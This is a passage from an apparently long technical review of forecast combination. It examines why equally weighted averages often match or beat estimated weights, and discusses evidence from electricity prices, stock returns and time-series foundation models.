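Researchers normally fit each model first and then estimate the weights with the fitted models held fixed. Uncertainty about the models' parameters then adds noise to the comparison, which can easily hide the small effect of a moderate change in the weights on accuracy. Frazier and colleagues also prove that the test statistic does not follow the normal distribution from which researchers take their critical values. When the two combinations are equally good, the test hardly ever rejects, although it should do so 5% of the time.

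In one example, a series depends on its last two values, and each of two models uses one of them. Each sample is split evenly between estimation and evaluation. When the best weight on the first model was 0.25, the test rejected equal weights less than half the time in every sample of fewer than 1,000 observations, or 250 years of quarterly data. If a study of 80 or 100 quarters finds no significant advantage for estimated weights, that is therefore very little evidence that they have none. The same applies to comparisons before and after a break.

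Low statistical power explains the many findings of no significant difference, but not why equal weights so often have the lower measured error, as in seven of Clemen and Winkler's eight cases. For that to happen, estimating the weights must add some forecast error, or the best weights must be close to equal.

Frazier and colleagues recommend estimating the models and the weights in a single step, so that each model's parameters are chosen to make the combination accurate rather than the model itself. They show that, except in trivial cases, this gives more accurate combinations in large samples, and that it removes the puzzle from an earlier study of daily stock returns. But a central bank that combines survey answers can't re-estimate the respondents' models, so the method can't be used for most of the records in this section.

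### Which forecasts get into the comparison

The way forecasts are selected for economic records also favours equal weights. Clemen and Winkler used four leading forecasting organisations and noted that averaging makes sense when the forecasters are in the same "league". The European survey invites professionals, and the filter for missing data keeps only those who answered regularly for years. Such screening helps the plain average, as noted in the second section. Aiolfi and colleagues point out that the puzzle would disappear if poor forecasts dominated the set, and the results for the varied networks come close to showing this.

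Screening is a form of weighting, because a discarded forecast gets a weight of zero. When equal weights seem unbeatable on a carefully selected panel, part of their success comes from the selection. A screen based on past accuracy may also remove the crude models that, as Hendry and Clements argue, can recover sooner after a break.

The published results are also subject to selection. Luo and colleagues and Ballarin and colleagues each propose or develop methods and report that those methods beat the average by a wide margin. Genre and colleagues and Aiolfi and colleagues mostly compare existing methods and find the average hard to beat. Researchers have little reason to publish a new method that loses to the average, so studies that introduce methods probably overstate the gains. But a study that confirms the well-known forecast combination puzzle is also easier to publish than one with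 no clear pattern. Nobody can work out the net effect of these two biases from the published studies alone.

### What evidence could blame a break

Evidence cited by Aiolfi and colleagues suggests that the best weights change over time. Elliott and Timmermann found significant changes in the best weights on survey and time-series forecasts, and Stock and Watson found in a 1996 study that most of the economic series they examined were unstable. Neither result establishes that the changes are large enough to make estimated weights worse than equal ones, rather than just imperfect.

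To attribute a loss to a break, a researcher would first need to date the break from something other than the forecast comparison, such as a pandemic or a change in monetary policy. Otherwise it is too easy to find a date at which the weights happened to fail. The researcher would then test whether the best weights themselves changed. With two forecasts, the covariance weight is a regression coefficient, so the researcher can estimate it before and after the date and test whether the two values are equal. The F tests on the pandemic years are tests of the size of the average error, not of the weights.

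The researcher also needs to know how much worse than equal weights the estimated weights would have done without the break. One way to estimate this is to fit weights on windows of the same length within a stable period and evaluate them in that period. If they already do worse than equal weights there, as the fixed-penalty weights did before 2020, the break can account only for the additional loss. The comparison should use absolute differences in MSFE as well as ratios, because a large common shock moves every ratio closer to one. This still doesn't fully separate the effect of the break from that of sampling error, because when a break makes the forecasts differ more, the same sampling error in the weights raises MSFE by more.

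Finally, comparing weights after a break requires a long enough record. In the worked example where the two variances swap, the old weights have an MSFE of 1.857 and equal weights have 1.1875. If the errors are normal and independent, the average difference in squared errors reaches twice its standard error only after about 16 outcomes. That is four years of quarterly data, even though the forecasters' accuracy reverses completely, and the pandemic comparison has only two years. Smaller changes would take longer to detect, and another break might occur in the meantime. Combining records from several countries would shorten the wait if their breaks came at different times, but would help much less if one shock hit them all in the same quarter.

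## What electricity, financial and machine-learning forecasts show

Electricity market forecasts produce new errors every day, whereas a panel of economists provides only a few dozen past errors per forecaster. Longer records reduce the sampling error in the weights, so any remaining loss needs another explanation. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use such records, and some also combine time-series foundation models. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models pretrained on series from many sources that can forecast new series without retraining.

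### Electricity prices

*Forecast combination under temporal constraints* combines four forecasts of day-ahead electricity prices in Germany and Spain, where an auction around noon sets a price for every hour of the next day. The forecasts come from a linear autoregression, a group of neural networks, a decision-tree method and a large pretrained model called MITRA. Each model forecasts the 24 hourly prices, the average prices of blocks of two to twelve hours, and the average for the whole day, 60 quantities in all.

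These forecasts can contradict each other, because the average of a model's 24 hourly forecasts may differ from its forecast for the day. The study therefore combines the models and makes the results consistent in a single step, using the covariances of all 240 errors. The full covariance matrix has 28,920 distinct entries, which the study estimates from 1,085 days. The three restricted versions keep 7,320, 600 and 240 of these entries.

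The next table gives the mean absolute error, in euros per megawatt-hour, of the hourly forecasts from 2021 to 2024. All versions that use covariances also apply linear shrinkage.

| Method | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 21.87 | 15.41 |
| Equal weights, then made consistent | 21.13 | 15.13 |
| Variances only | 21.28 | 15.36 |
| Covariances between models for the same price | 22.30 | 16.76 |
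| Covariances within each model | 20.49 | 15.04 |
| Full covariance matrix | 22.14 | 16.15 |

The full matrix did worse than equal weights, by 1.2% in Germany and 4.8% in Spain. Sampling error is a plausible reason. If all 240 errors were uncorrelated and had a variance of one, every eigenvalue of the true matrix would be one, but the eigenvalues of an estimate from 1,085 days would range from about 0.28 to 2.16. The weight formula relies most on the combinations of errors with the smallest estimated variances, which the sample understates.

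Sampling error is a much weaker explanation for the poor results of the version that keeps only the covariances between models for the same price. Adding these covariances to the variances raised the error by 4.8% in Germany and 9.1% in Spain. But each price requires only a four-by-four matrix, and by the formula from the second section, estimating it from 1,085 errors should raise the MSFE by only about 0.3%. Even an increase several times larger would be far below the observed ones.

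Part of the problem may be that the study estimates the covariances from in-sample errors, the errors each model makes on the data used to fit it. A flexible model fits those data more closely than it predicts new prices, so its in-sample errors are a poor guide to its future ones. Dropping the decision-tree model from the best combination lowered the German error from 20.49 to 20.36, possibly because small in-sample errors had given that model too much weight. The study suggests instead that the model mostly duplicated the others.

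The test period also includes a real shift, the energy crisis of 2021 and 2022, when European electricity prices rose to record levels. The first estimation window ended in December 2020, before these price rises. If the crisis hurt some models more than others, it may also have changed the best weights. The main results average over all four years, so they can't separate the effect of the crisis from the effect of using in-sample errors to set the weights. Computing the weights from past out-of-sample errors and scoring the combined forecasts year by year would help separate the two.

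The best version lowered the error by 6.3% in Germany and 2.4% in Spain compared with an equal-weighted average. Much of this gain came from making the forecasts consistent, which a forecaster can also do after taking an equal-weighted average. Compared with an average made consistent in this way, the gain is 3.0% in Germany and 0.6% in Spain. The best version also treats the errors of different models as uncorrelated, so it omits the covariances that distinguish covariance weights from inverse-MSFE weights.

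The type of shrinkage affected the error much less than the choice of which covariances to keep. On the German data, three nonlinear shrinkage methods had errors of about 20.54 with the best structure and 22.8 with the full covariance matrix, both slightly worse than linear shrinkage.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Kim and colleagues combine a fixed forecasting model with two correction methods. The static corrector learns once from the training data, while the online corrector keeps learning from new errors. Their exponentially weighted average uses only each forecast's own losses, so it doesn't require estimating covariances.

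They tested this on seven public data sets with four original models, two of them foundation models, forecasting 96 steps ahead. The table gives the change in MSFE relative to the original forecast across the 28 pairs of data set and model.

| Method | Average change | Worst pair | Pairs improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static corrector alone | −2.24% | −0.09% | 28 |
| Equal weights on all three forecasts | −1.54% | +9.06% | 24 |
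| Exponentially weighted average | −3.99% | +0.15% | 25 |

The largest gain for the exponentially weighted average was 11.5%. Its worst-case loss was small in these tests, but the regret bound doesn't guarantee a loss that small on a single series. Equal weights did badly for exchange rates, where they gave a third of the weight to the online corrector even though it raised the MSFE by 65% on its own. Inverse-MSFE weights based on recent errors reduced the worst loss but stayed close to equal on almost every pair.

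Covariances would have added little here. Kim and colleagues also computed the fixed weights that minimise squared error over the test data, using the products of different forecasts' errors as well as each forecast's squared errors. Even though these weights were chosen with hindsight, their median improvement over the exponentially weighted average was only 0.8 percentage points.

Delayed outcomes also increased the error on the exchange-rate data. One version combined only the original forecast and the online corrector. Its weights started equal and could not change until the first complete outcome arrived, after 96 steps. The corrector's weight fell to zero between steps 144 and 156, but the combination's MSFE over the whole test was still 5.8% higher than the original forecast's. Choosing the starting weights using earlier data removed this excess error.

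When outcomes arrive late, any weights based on past errors perform worse, including covariance weights. Suppose the variances in the worked example swap at regular intervals, as in the third section. If outcomes arrive h periods late, the old weights stay in use for another h periods after each swap, with an excess squared error of 0.893, four times that of equal weights. Without delay, estimated weights beat equal weights only when swaps are at least 4/3 of a window apart. The delay therefore adds 4h periods to that minimum. With a 40-quarter window, a one-year delay raises it from 53 quarters to 69.

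Long forecasts also overlap heavily. Two 96-step forecasts made one step apart share 95 outcomes, so thousands of forecast errors may contain far fewer independent ones.

### Outcomes that are revised

Kim and colleagues also applied their method to the day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand that grid operators publish for seven European zones. The combination lowered the MSFE in all seven, by anywhere from almost nothing to 57%. Where the published forecast was already accurate, the online corrector alone raised the MSFE by 85%, and a corrector fitted once on held-out data raised it by 102%. Equal weights lowered the MSFE in only four zones, because they gave harmful corrections as much weight as the other forecasts.

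Grid operators first publish provisional demand figures and later settled ones. When Kim and colleagues trained the method on provisional figures and scored it on settled ones, only four of the seven zones improved. The forecasts then shared a bias that no weights summing to one could remove. Training on settled figures restored the gains in all seven zones, whether those figures were available immediately or after 30 days. Settled figures can take months to appear, so these delays may be optimistic.

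Revisions can also distort the weights. Each error measured against the provisional figure equals the final error minus the later revision, r. If r has the same covariance with every forecast's final error, it acts as a common shock and leaves the covariance weights unchanged, although it may add noise to their estimates. The weights change if one forecaster is better at predicting the provisional figure than the final one.

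For example, suppose the final errors are those of the worked example (variances of 1 and 2.25, covariance 0.75). Suppose also that the revision has a variance of 1 and that its covariance with the final errors is zero for the first forecast and 0.75 for the second. Measured against provisional figures, the error variances are then 2 and 1.75, with a covariance of 1. The weight on the first forecast drops from 0.857 to 0.429, and the MSFE against final figures rises from 0.964 to 1.286. Equal weights would have given 1.1875. A longer record does not correct the weights, because every error in it is measured against provisional figures.

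### Stock returns

Investors build minimum-variance portfolios with the same formula that gives covariance weights, but they use the covariances of asset returns instead of forecast errors. Feng and colleagues apply this formula to 13 forecasts of the US equity premium, each based on a single predictor, such as the dividend-price ratio or the Treasury bill rate.

In the data used to fit the weights, from 1996 to 2006, optimal weights lowered the one-month MSFE by 14.9% compared with the historical average return, and equal weights lowered it by 3.3%. In the test period, January 2007 to August 2019, both did worse than the historical average at this horizon.

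Overfitting could account for most of the early advantage. Fitting 12 free weights to 132 months of data lowers the in-sample MSFE by about 9% even when equal weights are optimal. The observed advantage over equal weights was 12%. By the formula from the second section, the same estimated weights would raise the MSFE on new data by about 10%, while the best single predictor lowered it by less than 1%. Sampling error was therefore enough to make the optimal weights fail at one month without a structural break, although the test period includes the 2008 financial crisis.

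Optimal weights did much better at horizons of 12 and 24 months, especially when Feng and colleagues estimated them only from more recent errors. However, the 129 two-year forecasts in the test overlap so much that they cover only about six separate two-year periods.

Inverse-MSFE weights that discounted old errors by a factor of 0.9 had the lowest MSFE at three and six months in nearly all the sample splits. At two years, their MSFE was 57% below that of the historical average, compared with about 9% for the best single predictor. A gain this large from positive weights is reason to check whether they used future information, because the error of a two-year forecast is not known until two years after the forecast is made. The main description of the sample split does not include a gap to prevent this.

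Feng and colleagues' method estimates optimal weights on early data, then uses later data to decide how far to shrink them towards equal weights. At one month, it beat the historical average in every sample split, by up to 5.4%, while optimal and equal weights both did worse than the historical average. When the data were extended to 2024 to include the pandemic, the method still led at one month, but gains were smaller overall.

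The method usually shrank the weights most of the way to equality. Feng and colleagues prove that no shrinkage is needed if the covariance matrix is constant, but the proof assumes that the forecaster knows the matrix. In practice, heavy shrinkage can mean that the covariances changed or that the sample was too short to estimate them.

In the split that Feng and colleagues examine most closely, the window for the optimal weights starts with only six months of errors for 13 forecasts, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse at first. The window grows monthly and contains about 100 months by early 2015, when the method began to rely more on the optimal weights. They connect this change with a rise in US interest rates, a crash in Chinese stocks and the fall in oil prices, but the larger sample is a simpler explanation.

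Their evidence that equal weights are nearly optimal at short horizons has a similar weakness. They compare the largest eigenvalue of the error covariance matrix with the sum of all its entries divided by N. The two are equal when the errors' main common movement affects every forecast equally. A large common shock brings them close whatever the best weights are. In the second section's example with a common shock of variance 7.5, the two numbers are 15.90 and 15.88, but the optimal weights are 0.857 and 0.143. The near match reflects how little good weights can reduce the total error, and it does not show that those weights are nearly equal.

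### Weights for foundation models

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REATS*, train a language model to choose weights for four forecasting models. The language model receives a description of the series, including its trend, seasonality and outliers, along with the weights that worked best on similar stretches of the training data. It then writes out its reasoning and gives weights for that forecast.

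The baseline is a set of fixed optimal weights from the covariance-weight formula, with no bias correction and no negative weights. The forecaster estimates these weights from either the training period (the first 70% of each series) or the validation period (the next 10%). The last 20% is the test period. The table gives the average MSFE over eight public data sets.

| Weights | Four foundation models | Four smaller models |
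|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.190 | 0.317 |
| Inverse-MSFE, training period | 0.173 | 0.142 |
| Optimal, training period | 0.161 | 0.135 |
| Optimal, validation period | 0.160 | 0.152 |
| Learned by the language model | 0.138 | 0.108 |

Optimal weights beat equal weights by a wide margin on average, but mostly because they avoided very poor forecasts. For the foundation models, three data sets (weather, electricity and traffic) account for 84% of the gain from validation-period weights. On the weather data, one model had an MSFE of 0.568 and another 0.004, and equal weighting gave each a weight of one quarter. One of the smaller models had an average MSFE of 1.67, which raised the error of their plain average. Dropping the obvious failures would have captured much of the gain without estimating covariances.

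On exchange rates, validation-period weights for the foundation models did slightly worse than equal weights, with an MSFE of 0.197 against 0.193. Training-period weights did better than both, at 0.170. The validation period for these daily data has only about 760 observations, enough for roughly eight separate 96-day forecasts. On the weather data, weights from the shorter, more recent validation period did better than those from the longer, older training period, with an MSFE of 0.007 against 0.043. These results fit the trade-off between sampling error and reliance on outdated forecast errors, although the study does not test for a break in either series.

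The language model reduced the MSFE by another 13% for the foundation models and 20% for the smaller ones, compared with the better set of optimal weights. Unlike those fixed weights, its weights can change from one forecast to the next. Zhang and colleagues also trained it on the smaller models and then used it to combine four foundation models that were not in its training data. Its MSFE was 0.144, against 0.156 for the best fixed weights. This tests a change in the set of forecasters, but not a change in the series. The method takes its examples from the training period, which may contain nothing similar to the data after a break.

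*SYNAPSE* (Das, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combines six foundation models on a benchmark of 23 data sets, weighting each model in proportion to the inverse of its recent error. The mean absolute error, relative to that of a simple seasonal forecast, was 0.771 for a plain average of the models and 0.728 for the best single model.

Each model also supplies a probability distribution for every outcome. Mixing these distributions with equal weights and using the median of the mixture scored 0.738, and adding the changing weights improved the score to 0.719. More than half the improvement over the plain average came from using the median of the equally weighted mixture. The changing weights helped most on data from web services and cloud computing, made almost no difference for sales, and slightly worsened results for data on nature.

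Das and colleagues argue for weights that change over time by showing how often the most accurate model changes. The model closest to the outcome changed at 14% to 58% of time steps, depending on the field and horizon. This is weak evidence that the models' skill changes. If six equally accurate models had independent errors, the closest one would change at five steps out of six on average, even if neither the series nor the models changed.

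The reported correlation between a measure of how unevenly a field's series vary and the method's gain over a median of the models is 0.32. With only seven fields, this could easily be due to chance. The correlation is 0.10 when the gain is measured against the equal-weight mixture, which isolates the effect of the weights.

The method also keeps updating the weights during a multi-step forecast, before any outcome is known. It does this by treating its own median forecast as the outcome, so models that agree with the group gain weight. Das and colleagues acknowledge that this may penalise a correct outlier.

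Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, avoid estimating weights from past errors. They simulate many series, each a weighted average of an ARIMA process and an exponential smoothing process driven by the same shocks. They then train a neural network to forecast such series directly, without fitting the two models separately and estimating weights to combine them. On real data, the network was competitive with equal weights and in some cases better, but its advantage was much smaller than the gains over equal weights in *REATS*. A researcher could add breaks to the simulated series so that the network learns how much to hedge against them, but this would work only for breaks like the simulated ones.

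### What fixed test periods leave out

Benchmarks show whether weights learned from one period work in a later one, across many kinds of series. They also reveal large failures, such as a corrector that doubles the squared error. But splitting each series only once into training, validation and test periods gives just one such comparison per series, and the result can depend on where the split falls.

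Changing only the test dates can change whether covariance weights beat equal weights. For example, suppose the variances in the worked example swap once and the forecaster never updates the covariance weights. Equal weights have an MSFE of 1.1875 both before and after the swap. If the swap comes just after the test ends, the covariance weights have an MSFE of 0.964 and beat equal weights. If the test starts later, so that the swap falls halfway through it, the covariance weights have an average MSFE of 1.41 and lose to equal weights.

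When weights keep adapting, an average over the whole test period can also hide the loss just after a break, as in the simulations. A study could instead start the same procedure at many dates and report the error at different times after a known event, such as the start of the energy crisis. None of the published averages above is broken down this way, even where the test period contains an obvious shift.

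There can also be less independent evidence than the number of data sets suggests. Four of the seven series in Kim and colleagues' main test come from two electricity transformers, each recorded at two frequencies. Each data set also appears in four of their 28 pairs. When they treated each data set as a single case, a test still found a difference between their combination and the original forecast, but not between their combination and the static corrector.

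Foundation models may have been trained on the benchmark series. A model trained on a series will have unusually small errors on it, so the estimated weights will favour that model. If its errors grow on new data, the change will look like a structural break even though the series itself has not changed. Forecasts archived before the outcomes existed, like those of the European grid operators, avoid this problem.
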